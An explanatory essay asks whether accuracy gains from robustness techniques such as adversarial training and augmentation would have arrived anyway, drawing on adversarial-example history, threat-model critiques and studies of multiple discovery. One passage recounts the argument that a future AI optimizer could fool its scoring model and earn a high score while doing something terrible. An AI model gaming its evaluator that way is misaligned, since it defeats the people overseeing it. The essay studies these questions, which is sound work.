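# Would capability gains credited to robustness research have happened anyway?

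## What does it mean to credit a gain in capability to robustness research?

The stated goal of robustness research, a branch of machine learning, is to keep models performing well when someone attacks them, when noise or bad weather degrades their inputs, or when they meet something unusual. Mainstream generalization research aims to reduce mistakes on ordinary data. The two overlap because several techniques associated with robustness, such as training on deliberately misleading inputs or on masked and mixed images, can also reduce those mistakes. This overlap worries some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. If capability is itself a source of risk, safety research that makes AI more capable may partly defeat its own purpose. How serious this concern is depends in particular on whether other people would have developed the same techniques anyway.

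### The basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". To train a network, engineers feed it examples with known labels and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss on these examples is called the training loss.

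A network can reduce its training loss by memorizing examples, so engineers hold some examples back and test the network on those. The test error is the share it gets wrong, and generalization is the ability to do well on such unseen examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a modest network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It made no errors on the training images but got 1.64 percent of the test images wrong. A much simpler linear classifier had a smaller gap between its training error (6.7 percent) and test error (7.4 percent), but it was the worse model because it got more test images wrong. Most of this debate is about clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on ordinary, unaltered test data.

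One common way to improve generalization is augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data. A cropped or shifted photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, and training on such copies makes a network less likely to treat the cat's position as important. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that state-of-the-art vision models were already trained on deformed inputs, and they gave "robustness" as one of the reasons. The word was therefore in mainstream use, in a loose sense, before robustness to attack became a popular topic in deep learning.

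A perturbation is a small change, to an input or to some quantity inside the network. It may be random, or someone may choose it to raise the loss, and the difference turns out to be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that the network assigned l to the altered image:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its normal range.

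Here f is the network and ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary geometric length of the change. The search succeeded on every network and every sample that Szegedy and colleagues tried, and the changes were hard to see. Accuracy on the altered digits fell to zero, yet it was still 51 percent on digits made hardly readable by random noise about sixteen times as strong. Many altered images also fooled other networks trained from scratch on different data. They called these inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then added such inputs to the training data, a procedure now called adversarial training, and reported a lower test error on MNIST.

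Corruption robustness concerns damage that nobody designed, such as blur, sensor noise or fog. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines a network as robust to a corruption when it performs about as well on corrupted samples as on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test for this, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They found negligible change in relative corruption robustness between AlexNet, the classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet family. So, at least over that period, mainstream progress on clean accuracy did not by itself improve relative corruption robustness. They also found that a defense against adversarial examples gave substantial robustness to common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed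 it.

General capabilities are broadly useful kinds of performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list accuracy on typical tasks, decision making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems as examples. They use the term capabilities externality (also known as capabilities spillover) for an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of a researcher's attempt to improve a safety measure.

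Spillover from robustness research to general capabilities is unusual. In a post he co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks judged that nearly all methods for adversarial robustness in vision do not improve clean accuracy, and that adversarial training dramatically reduced it. For text he made one exception, for misleading examples that people write by hand, which seemed to improve general capabilities. The techniques whose origin is in dispute are therefore selected for having improved capabilities.

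### Measured gain and counterfactual gain

Suppose a woman sets out on foot for a railway station half an hour away. A neighbor pulls over at once and drives her there in five minutes, which saves her twenty-five minutes compared with walking. But without the lift, she would have flagged down a bus that was three minutes behind the car and takes ten minutes to reach the station. Compared with what she would otherwise have done, the lift saved her eight minutes. If her train left twenty minutes after she set out, she would have caught it with or without the lift.

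Papers on training techniques report the first sort of number. Researchers train a model with and without the technique, holding everything else fixed. The measured gain is a₁ − a₀, where a₁ is the accuracy with the technique and a₀ is the accuracy of the baseline. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can check it. Nothing replaces the technique in the baseline, just as nothing replaced the car when the alternative was walking.

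The counterfactual gain is A(t) − A*(t), where A(t) is the accuracy the field had reached at date t and A*(t) is the accuracy it would have reached by then without the research in question. Nobody can observe A*. The gain also depends on the date, so it might start out as large as the measured gain and drop to zero when someone else publishes the same idea. It might be small from the beginning if another technique does nearly the same job. The earliest accuracy gain from adversarial examples already had such an alternative, since dropout, a mainstream technique, delivered much of the same improvement over the plain baseline. The counterfactual gain could in principle be negative, if the research drew good people away from something better.

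The measured gain can thus be large even when the counterfactual gain is close to zero, and an argument that safety research has sped up AI has to show a counterfactual gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, say that safety work should improve safety by more than would have happened "by default". It seems only fair to apply the same counterfactual standard to the harms of safety work as they apply to its benefits.

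This raises two questions. The historical one is whether the technique would have come anyway and, if so, how much later. The other is what counts as spillover from safety research. An engineer who cares only about test error might borrow an idea from the literature on attacks and get a more accurate classifier. A student who worries about AI catastrophe might design an augmentation that any vision lab could have tried. Only the student's work qualifies if the criterion is motive, but the engineer's may also qualify if the criterion is effect. Answering the historical question does not settle which criterion is right.

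### Three histories to compare with

People who say "without robustness research" may have quite different histories in mind, and at least three are worth distinguishing.

| Comparison | What it removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| No safety-motivated researchers | The people who chose robustness in order to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and their papers | Computer security, scientific curiosity, and the demand for products that work |
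| No robustness goal | All work whose stated aim is performance under attack, corruption or unusual inputs, whatever the motive behind it | The pursuit of lower test error, and the bare knowledge that small perturbations can fool a network |
| No adversarial examples | The observation that tiny, chosen perturbations fool accurate networks, and every idea that grew out of it | Work on blur, noise and other corruptions, and the safety-motivated researchers, with one topic fewer |

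The three comparisons differ in kind, because the first removes safety-motivated researchers, the second removes robustness as a goal, and the third removes the discovery of adversarial examples. Suppose a safety-motivated student designs an augmentation against fog and blur. Under the first two comparisons, the augmentation would not exist until someone else thought of it, but under the third it would still exist. Now suppose a mainstream engineer builds a regularizer after reading about adversarial examples. It would still exist without the safety-motivated researchers, and probably without robustness as a goal, but it would be much less likely to exist if nobody had ever noticed adversarial examples.

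The second comparison removes the goal of robustness but not the researchers who pursued it. Presumably a fair number of them would have worked on generalization instead, making an independent discovery more likely. The field may therefore lose less in this comparison than a count of the missing papers would suggest.

### What the researchers were after

The comparisons matter more because robustness researchers have had different purposes, the oldest of which is computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the email readable. These researchers had an opponent in mind. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and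 colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013, begins by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and power to change the data. It then uses the gradient to find the changes that most rapidly lower a detector's maliciousness score, so that malicious PDF files go undetected. The attack takes into account that an attacker can add content to a PDF but cannot feasibly remove it. The attacker also wants the detector to be confidently wrong, because a defender can catch a file that barely passes by slightly adjusting the detection threshold.

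Szegedy and colleagues came to much the same perturbations out of curiosity about what networks learn. Their paper's first finding is that individual units inside a network are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Its second concerns the assumption that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify very similar images correctly. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was looking for the smallest change that would turn one class into another and expected something like an altered background or a reshaped object, but the changes were almost invisible. Biggio and Roli describe the two teams' results as a parallel discovery from different premises. They have a priority claim to defend, but they point out that Ian Goodfellow, an author on Szegedy's paper, has given the same explanation in a talk.

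Because two groups found adversarial examples while working on different problems, the history in which nobody found them is the hardest to believe. Both groups would have had to miss them, and so would anyone who came later.

Curiosity continued to motivate research after the discovery. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* treats adversarial robustness as a tool for studying deep learning. The work it reviews includes an attempt to predict a network's test accuracy from training data alone, using the size of the smallest perturbation to each training point that changes the network's answer. Such work is robustness research by topic, but the researchers doing it want to know why networks generalize.

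A third purpose is reliability in deployment, even when there is no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C partly as a way to identify which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and a car should ignore one that appears on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each such case is rare, but there are endlessly many, and even models trained on petabytes of driving data failed on them. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that there are incentives to make systems partly robust, and doubt only that those incentives extend to events outside past experience. This matters for the first comparison because companies that sell cars would have paid for some of this work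 even if no one had ever worried about catastrophe.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written to reduce catastrophic risk. It defines safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks, and illustrates the danger with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. It keeps existential risk, the possibility that AI permanently ruins humanity's prospects, in the background. Hendrycks later explained in the forum post that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In the post he argues openly that future AI systems may pursue goals that another model scores, and that if a clever optimizer can find inputs that fool the scoring model, as an attacker fools an image classifier, it can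 earn a high score while doing something terrible.

A reader who sorted papers by their introductions would therefore misclassify at least this one, or classify it with less confidence than its authors could. The first comparison depends on motives, which often aren't public even when a paper states its aim. That makes it the hardest of the three to apply to any particular paper, even though it is the one at issue in the worry about safety research.

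The post also contains evidence about the first comparison. It rates how neglected research areas are on a scale of up to three dots. Adversarial robustness gets one, with the comment that numerous researchers already work on it, while areas such as honest AI, which hardly anyone outside the safety community had taken up, get three. By this account, safety-motivated researchers were a minority in adversarial robustness, and most of the work would remain without them. But the rating describes the field when the post was written, by which time it was already crowded. It doesn't show who had a given idea first, and one person having the right idea early is enough to change when a gain arrives.

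### How well the stated threats matched the work

By 2018 most papers on defenses against small perturbations were framed as security research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined this claim by looking for the threats it implied. They classified attackers by what they can submit to a system. The most restricted attacker is given an input and can change it only so slightly that no human could tell. Others must preserve some content or avoid looking suspicious, and the least restricted can submit anything.

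Gilmer and colleagues easily found real cases for the looser rules. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film it off a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers write whatever gets the advertisement through. A thief with a stolen phone can hold any object in front of the face scanner. But they could not find one compelling example for the strictest rule, under which the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original. Yet well over fifty recent defense papers had adopted a version of that rule, in which the attacker gets a randomly drawn example and may change it by at most a small amount ε, according to some mathematical measure of distance.

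They went through the scenarios that those papers cited. The most common one was a stop sign with a subtle pattern that causes a self-driving car to crash. Someone who wants that result can knock the sign over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Malware authors have no reason to start from a random malicious file and change it as little as possible. A forged check that fools the bank's machine still has to get past a teller who compares it with the image.

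Their other objection concerns clean accuracy. An attacker can submit ordinary, unperturbed inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. They list eleven papers whose defenses raised test error, making the defended models easier to break this way than undefended ones. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees in a separate subsection. He argues that a few errors that an attacker can find easily and repeat at will may be worse for security than many scattered ones, so the number of errors is not what matters most. He adds in a footnote that studying small perturbations is useful basic research even if no present threat requires it.

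The critique has limits that its authors acknowledge. They had to infer the rules from experimental protocols because many papers did not state them clearly. They also exempted older security work on spam and malware, as well as perturbation studies whose goal was generalization. They showed a mismatch between the threats that one large group of papers invoked and the experiments in those papers, but did not claim that anyone was insincere.

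Gilmer and colleagues wrote that much of the research grew out of the observation by Szegedy and colleagues, "with no security motivation attached". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small-distance rule as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 they had not. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that the field might do better to present such defenses as contributions to machine learning, because an error found by an adversary is still an error and worth removing.

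If Gilmer and colleagues are right, much of the research presented as security work was really about why networks make mistakes on inputs close to ones they get right. Some of it might therefore have gone ahead under another name even if robustness had never been a goal. That inference calls for caution, though, because the toy problem also gave researchers a number to compete on. Gilmer and colleagues take the volume of papers as evidence of how much a quantifiable set of rules encourages follow-up work. Without such a measure, the same question might have drawn far fewer researchers.

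### Authors in two fields

A paper's field is also an unreliable guide to its authors' field. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, had helped to build AlexNet, the classifier whose failures the paper shows. Christian Szegedy, the paper's first author, also designed image classifiers for low test error. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which Gilmer and colleagues count in the defense literature, is by Ekin Cubuk, Barret Zoph, Samuel Schoenholz and Quoc Le. Zoph and Le were already known for using one network to search for the design of a better one, a mainstream aim. Nicholas Carlini became known for breaking defenses, and then co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with John Schulman of OpenAI, who specialized in reinforcement learning.

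Researchers who work on both robustness and mainstream problems could have had an idea while working on one and published it under the other. This supports the case that the techniques would have come anyway, because without the robustness papers, many of their authors would still have been at the same labs with the same skills. It also weakens the obvious test of that case, which is to look for the techniques in mainstream papers that never mention attacks. Someone who wrote such a paper may still have spent the previous year thinking about attacks.

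## How often would someone else have made the same discovery?

The counterfactual gain from a technique lasts only until somebody else would have found it, so its size depends on how likely that was and how soon it would have happened. Sociologists of science use the term "multiple discovery" for cases where two or more groups find the same thing independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and, more modestly, the two teams that came across adversarial examples did so from different directions. Attempts to measure how often this happens suggest that most discoveries have no second discoverer, although ideas that many people already want are probably an exception.

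### Lists of cases

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of discoveries made independently by more than one person in 1922, with 148 cases. The sociologist Robert Merton had counted 264 by 1961, and Dean Simonton later collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand, as Li, Lin and Wu recount in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025). Merton concluded that discoveries are more or less inevitable once the surrounding knowledge has grown far enough.

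The law professor Mark Lemley (2011) goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing that two or more teams independently produced almost every significant technology at roughly the same time. At least eight people have a claim to inventing the steamboat, which popular history credits to Robert Fulton, and different American states granted patents on it to different claimants. In Lemley's account, many people see the same opportunity when a new demand appears or an input such as batteries suddenly gets cheap.

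A list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are without a count of the discoveries made only once. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiple discoveries but did not count the single ones. Brian Potter makes the same point about inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, though he grants that the number of examples means multiple invention can't be particularly rare. Lemley cites evidence that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers, but this figure has the same problem, because a patent on something that nobody else ever makes is unlikely to end up in court.

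The lists also favor famous inventions, and scholars have searched for rival inventors of these far more thoroughly than they would for an ordinary patent. It is also often unclear what counts as the same discovery, and critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for this vagueness. "The steamboat" had many inventors because the description is so broad. Lemley says that James Watt contributed a particular implementation of the steam engine, not the concept, and fewer people came up with that implementation. Likewise, a training technique can have many inventors if it is described loosely, such as "train on altered images", but only one if it is defined by an exact recipe. For estimating the counterfactual gain, the exact recipe matters less than whether the alternative would have raised accuracy by as much.

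Even when someone else does make the same discovery, it may take a long time. *Re-inventing Willis*, which tabulates mathematical models that several people found, reports that Barabási and Albert rediscovered in 1999 a process that Simon had published in 1955. Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) names a Scottish mathematician who did it again in 1905 and an Italian entomologist who did it in 1907.

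### Attempts to measure a rate

To estimate the rate of duplicate discovery, a researcher has to start with a population of projects and find out how many had a duplicate. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this.

The oldest evidence is a survey from the spring of 1966, in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another researcher had ever beaten them to a result. According to Clancy, 63 percent said this had happened at least once, but that figure covers all the projects in a person's career. Hagstrom also asked about current research, which is more useful for estimating the risk per project, and 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk is constant throughout, which gives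 about 2.5 percent per project. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because scientists who learn of a rival's result may drop the project and no longer count it as current.

The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require teams to deposit each finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these deposits to look for races, in which two teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. Neither team can have copied the other's finished result. The deposits also include projects that never reached print, which a search of published papers would miss.

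Researchers identified 1,611 races to determine the same molecular structure between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 percent of all projects. A finished project had a 2.9 percent chance of losing such a race. In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden deposited structures of the same enzyme complex a week apart in the spring of 2013. The Irvine structure became public in June and the Leiden structure in August. Without the Irvine team, biologists would presumably have waited two more months for the structure.

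The 2.9 percent covers only the few months between deposit and release. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their experimental data, but not yet deposited a structure, when a rival's came out. In the sample with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 of these earlier losses, compared with 979 between deposit and release. The risk of being scooped at some point during a project must therefore be well above 2.9 percent.

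Duplicates are harder to find in fields where the questions have no single right answer. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues searched 6,456 papers by people interested in that field for technical words new to the collection. They found five that more than one paper introduced in the same year and that appeared in every later year: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". They classed 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these words as independent. Clancy reports a looser count from the same research. Of the 3,488 new words that reappeared in at least one later year, 197 (5.6 percent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. He thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible after allowing for authors who used a new word in several of their own papers.

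It is doubtful whether this measures duplicated discoveries at all. As Painter and colleagues emphasize, the words were new to the collection but not to science. One of the papers that introduced "triglyceride" was about the maturation of rat lungs, and another was about metabolic syndrome in Samoans. Such papers show several people bringing a concept into a field at once, but if either of these two had not been written, the other would not have replaced it.

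Citations can also reveal duplicate discoveries. Michaël Bikard, who describes his method in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, as they do when crediting two teams with one result. He found 10,927 pairs. Clancy divides this by the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed and gets roughly 0.03 percent, but he does not trust the result. The method can detect a pair only if both papers have attracted enough citations and the full text of several papers citing them together is available, and nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million could have met these conditions.

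Automatic searches for simultaneous discoveries can also count one team's work as two discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, trained a model on the citations among 55 million papers and looked for "twins" that later research treats almost identically. They examined the ten papers whose scores differed most between an older index and their own measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work. All ten were connected with a breakthrough that appeared in more than one paper. Some of these breakthroughs were independent discoveries, but others were single studies that the same authors had published in two parts.

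The lowest estimate, 0.02 percent, comes from patents and is about a hundredth of the figure for scientific papers. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Clancy divides all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 by about 6.3 million successful applications, generously assuming that every decision involved a genuine independent invention.

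That figure surely understates how often people have the same idea, since anyone who finds an existing patent has good reason not to apply. Clancy therefore makes a second estimate from applications that the patent office rejected because an earlier patent already covered them. He estimates that up to 8 percent of patents are reinvented over a decade, but says he hesitates to put much weight on this. Some of the rejected applicants may have been adapting an invention they knew about.

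### From a rate to a chance of rediscovery

All these studies count people who were working on the same thing at the same time. The question about robustness research is different, because it asks what would have happened if the first finder had never started. Clancy connects the two with a simple calculation. Suppose the chance that someone else publishes the idea in any given year is q, and that it stays the same every year. Then the chance that nobody has published it after n years is

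(1 − q)ⁿ.

He assumes a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else finds the idea, which leaves a 54 to 67 percent chance (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰) that it is still missing after twenty years. If a project takes two years instead of one, the 2 to 3 percent applies to each two-year period, and the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. For an important idea he tries 10 percent a year, and the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years falls to 12 percent.

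The figure from structural biology should arguably be converted to an annual rate before it goes into this formula. Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent is the chance of losing a race in a window of two to six months. If the window averages four months, the annual chance is about 8.5 percent, which is much closer to Clancy's figure for important ideas than to his figure for ordinary ones.

| Yearly chance that someone else publishes | Basis | Nobody within 5 years | Nobody within 20 years |
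|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Clancy's low case | 99.5% | 98% |
| 2% | Clancy's range for papers, lower end | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | Clancy's range for papers, upper end | 86% | 54% |
| 8.5% | Hill and Stein's 2.9%, over a four-month window | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | Clancy's supposition for important ideas | 59% | 12% |

The answer depends heavily on q and on the time horizon. Twenty years is a very long time in machine learning, and even if q is 10 percent a year, an idea is more likely than not to still be undiscovered after five years.

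One weak assumption, Clancy points out, is that the chance of someone else making the discovery stays constant. It might rise as people learn more about related problems, until the missing idea is obvious. It might also fall, because the field moves on and nobody returns to the question. In a fast-growing field with ever cheaper computing, a rise seems more likely for general-purpose techniques, but a technique designed for one type of network could easily go undiscovered if the field moves on before anyone else thinks of it.

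The other assumption is that every idea has the same chance of being rediscovered, which overstates how many ideas would be. Suppose a tenth of ideas each have a 25 percent chance per year of being rediscovered, and the rest each have a 0.3 percent chance. The average is about 2.8 percent, within Clancy's range. If every idea had that average chance, 57 percent would still not have been rediscovered after twenty years. With the unequal chances, the figure would be 85 percent, and almost none of those ideas would come from the popular tenth. An average rate therefore makes rediscovery look too likely for most ideas and much too unlikely for a few.

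Real discoveries do seem to be unequal in this way. Merton's model implied that the number of finders per discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when many independent attempts each have the same small chance of success. Discoveries with many finders would then be extremely rare. Li and colleagues tested this on Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, protein structures and a large set of influential journal articles. In all four they found a long tail, with more discoveries that had many finders than a Poisson distribution would produce.

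Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, which is a bigger claim than their method supports. They treat papers as versions of the same breakthrough if each displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cite the new paper without citing the old one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reasonably count as a pair because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but two papers can displace the same predecessor with quite different ideas. Their main test also included only articles with at least 100 citations, so it covers few ordinary discoveries.

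### Importance visible beforehand

Most of the evidence suggests that important ideas are more likely to attract several finders. Hill and Stein found that structures involved in races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. When they restricted the data to conditions resembling a race for a top journal, the chance of losing rose from 2.9 to 8.1 percent. Hagstrom found that more highly cited scientists were more likely to report that someone had anticipated them. In patent data that Clancy reviews, valuable patents were more likely to block a later application.

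But researchers have to choose a project before they know how many citations it will receive. In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that the projects with the highest scientific potential draw the most competitors. As Clancy explains, they predicted each structure's citations using only what a scientist could have known in advance, such as how many papers already dealt with the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with a high predicted value attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. In the extreme case of a Covid-19 vaccine, whose value everyone could see, INSEAD Knowledge counted more than 150 teams working on the problem.

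Clancy infers that the fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. Few people try for them, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else tries. This distinction also mostly reconciles Lemley with the low measured rates. His cases are inventions like the steamboat, which people clearly wanted once steam engines worked, while the studies of rates mostly cover discoveries that nobody was waiting for.

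### Communities that lost contact

The First World War provides some more direct evidence of what happens when one group must do without another's ideas. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side fell by 85 percent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before 1914, American papers resembled papers from the Central Powers about as closely as they resembled other American papers. That resemblance between the two sides then declined every year until the war ended. If scientists would have made the same discoveries without access to each other's work, the two sides' papers should have stayed about as similar as before.

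The Cold War interrupted contact between Soviet and American mathematicians for longer. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow, and Borjas and Doran, quoted by Clancy, say that American mathematicians did far less work in its subfields than you would expect from their numbers. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

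This difference in topics counts against the view that discoveries come at about the same time whoever makes them, but less than it seems to, because both sides could still have found the most important results. Clancy notes that the collapse of the Soviet Union had no clear large effect on the overall quality of mathematics, though he adds that the best ideas may have crossed the border anyway. In computing, the two sides did find the same important result. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* lists Stephen Cook's theorem, which founded the theory of NP-complete problems, as a simultaneous discovery, and Leonid Levin, who also found it, was working in the Soviet Union.

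For the comparison with a history without robustness as a goal, the separated communities are a better model than a lost race. Clancy's calculation removes a single team and leaves its rivals in place. That roughly fits a history without safety-motivated researchers, if they were a minority among people working on adversarial robustness. But removing robustness as a goal also removes the rivals' reason for working on the problem. The teams that lost to Irvine and other winners were also structural biologists, so a rediscovery rate that depends on them would not apply if structural biology disappeared. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the chance of rediscovery for this comparison, unless the former robustness researchers went on having similar ideas in their new jobs.

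### What carries over to machine learning

None of these rates comes from machine learning. Li and colleagues left out conference papers, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. Any argument for applying the rates to machine learning has to rest on how similar its conditions are to those in the fields studied.

Some conditions favor multiple discovery. Graphics processors played a role much like that of Lemley's cheap battery, making large neural networks practical for many groups at around the same time. Shared benchmarks also help, because everyone who trains image classifiers can see that a lower error on a standard test set would be valuable and can check within days whether a new trick achieves it.

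A benchmark shows researchers the goal but not how to reach it. For a structural biologist, the protein's shape is both the target and the discovery, but an engineer's target is a number that there may be dozens of ways to improve. Someone else may therefore reach the same accuracy with a different technique, and counts of duplicate discoveries miss this kind of replacement. However, very few people may be looking for a technique that seems unrelated to the number. Its value for accuracy is visible only afterwards, which makes it fragile in Clancy's sense. Once the first paper reports an improvement on a familiar benchmark, others can see that the direction is promising, so the earliest paper in a line of work is likely to be harder to replace than the tenth.

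Independence is also much harder to establish in machine learning. Hill and Stein could rule out copying because the Protein Data Bank kept deposits secret, and because 80 percent of the structural biologists they surveyed rarely or never circulated results before publication. Machine learning researchers routinely post preprints, so if two similar papers appear three months apart, the second team may have had the idea on its own, or it may have read the first paper and run its experiments quickly. This uncertainty affects the masking and mixing augmentations, which several groups published close together.

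Preprints can also hide people who would have made the same discovery. A student who would have had the idea next spring reads it this autumn and works on something else, so there is no record that they would have found it. In a field that shares its results so fast, the number of visible duplicates could therefore be too high, because some are not independent, or too low, because early publication prevented many independent ones.

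## Which of these techniques existed before neural network robustness became a field?

By 2013, when the first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks appeared, engineers had been training neural networks on noisy, shifted, stretched and partly erased inputs for more than twenty years. Most of them wanted lower test error or faster learning. Techniques published before 2013 can't have come from those papers, so there is much less doubt about their independence than there is for techniques in recent preprints. The clearest cases date from before 2004, when researchers began studying attacks on spam filters.

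### Noise and distortion as remedies for too little data

The simplest of these methods is to add a new random vector to each training input every time it is used, without changing the label. Sietsma and Dow's 1991 paper, *Creating artificial neural networks that generalize*, showed experimentally that this can improve generalization. Bishop (1995) cites this result in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*.

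Lasse Holmstrom and Petri Koistinen analyzed training with noise mathematically in a 1990 report. Their 1991 paper, *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, presented it as one of several cures for overfitting, alongside stopping training early and pruning the network. They trained a small network to tell which of two overlapping four-dimensional clouds a point came from. Replacing 44 original examples with 440 noisy ones cut the error rate from 28.1 to 18.9 percent. With 176 originals, it fell from 21.0 to 14.5 percent. The best possible classifier would get 11.6 percent wrong.

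The explanation offered for this gain was that a network trained with noise approximates kernel regression, a statistical method from 1964 that averages the training labels and gives closer examples more weight. Kernel regression did almost as well as the noisy network on the two clouds of points, and better on a separate curve-fitting task. So at least on small problems, an older method could have substituted for training with noise.

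Training with input noise spread quickly. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, already called it "a commonly used heuristic" for improving generalization. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, cited nine studies as examples of this benefit. Many people clearly had a use for the idea, although some of the nine studies probably built on others, so not all were independent discoveries.

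Other researchers altered images in ways that a person would recognize as harmless. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, a conference paper of 1991, cite work by Baird from 1990 for the practice of enlarging a training set with shifted or rotated copies. They thought this wasteful, because the copies are so similar to the originals that each one teaches the network very little. Their alternative treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Rotating a handwritten "3" moves the point along a curve, and the direction in which it sets off is the tangent vector. To compute it, they rotate the image very slightly, take the difference between the two images and divide by the angle. Tangent Prop then adds a term to the loss:

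total loss = ordinary loss + μ × (rate of change of the output along the tangent vector)²

where μ sets the strength of the term. A network that minimizes this loss learns that small rotations should not change its answer, without seeing any rotated images. Simard and Le Cun's team wanted to save data and training time. On a toy problem, Tangent Prop settled after 1,300 passes through the data, against 8,000 for training on extra points.

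In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt advised engineers in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* above all to get as large a training set as possible, and suggested enlarging it with elastically distorted copies of the images. They moved every pixel in a random direction, smoothed the movements so that neighboring pixels traveled together, and scaled the result to resemble the wavering of a writer's hand. Their network misread 0.6 percent of the MNIST test digits when trained with ordinary shifts, rotations and skews, and 0.4 percent when trained with elastic distortions, the best result they knew of.

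They listed Tangent Prop among the complications their network did not need, and suggested that slow computers might have been the reason for some such specialized techniques. The choice between two versions of the same idea had depended on how fast computers were. AlexNet's designers applied the version that was easier to program to photographs in 2012, training on random crops and mirror images to keep a very large network from overfitting.

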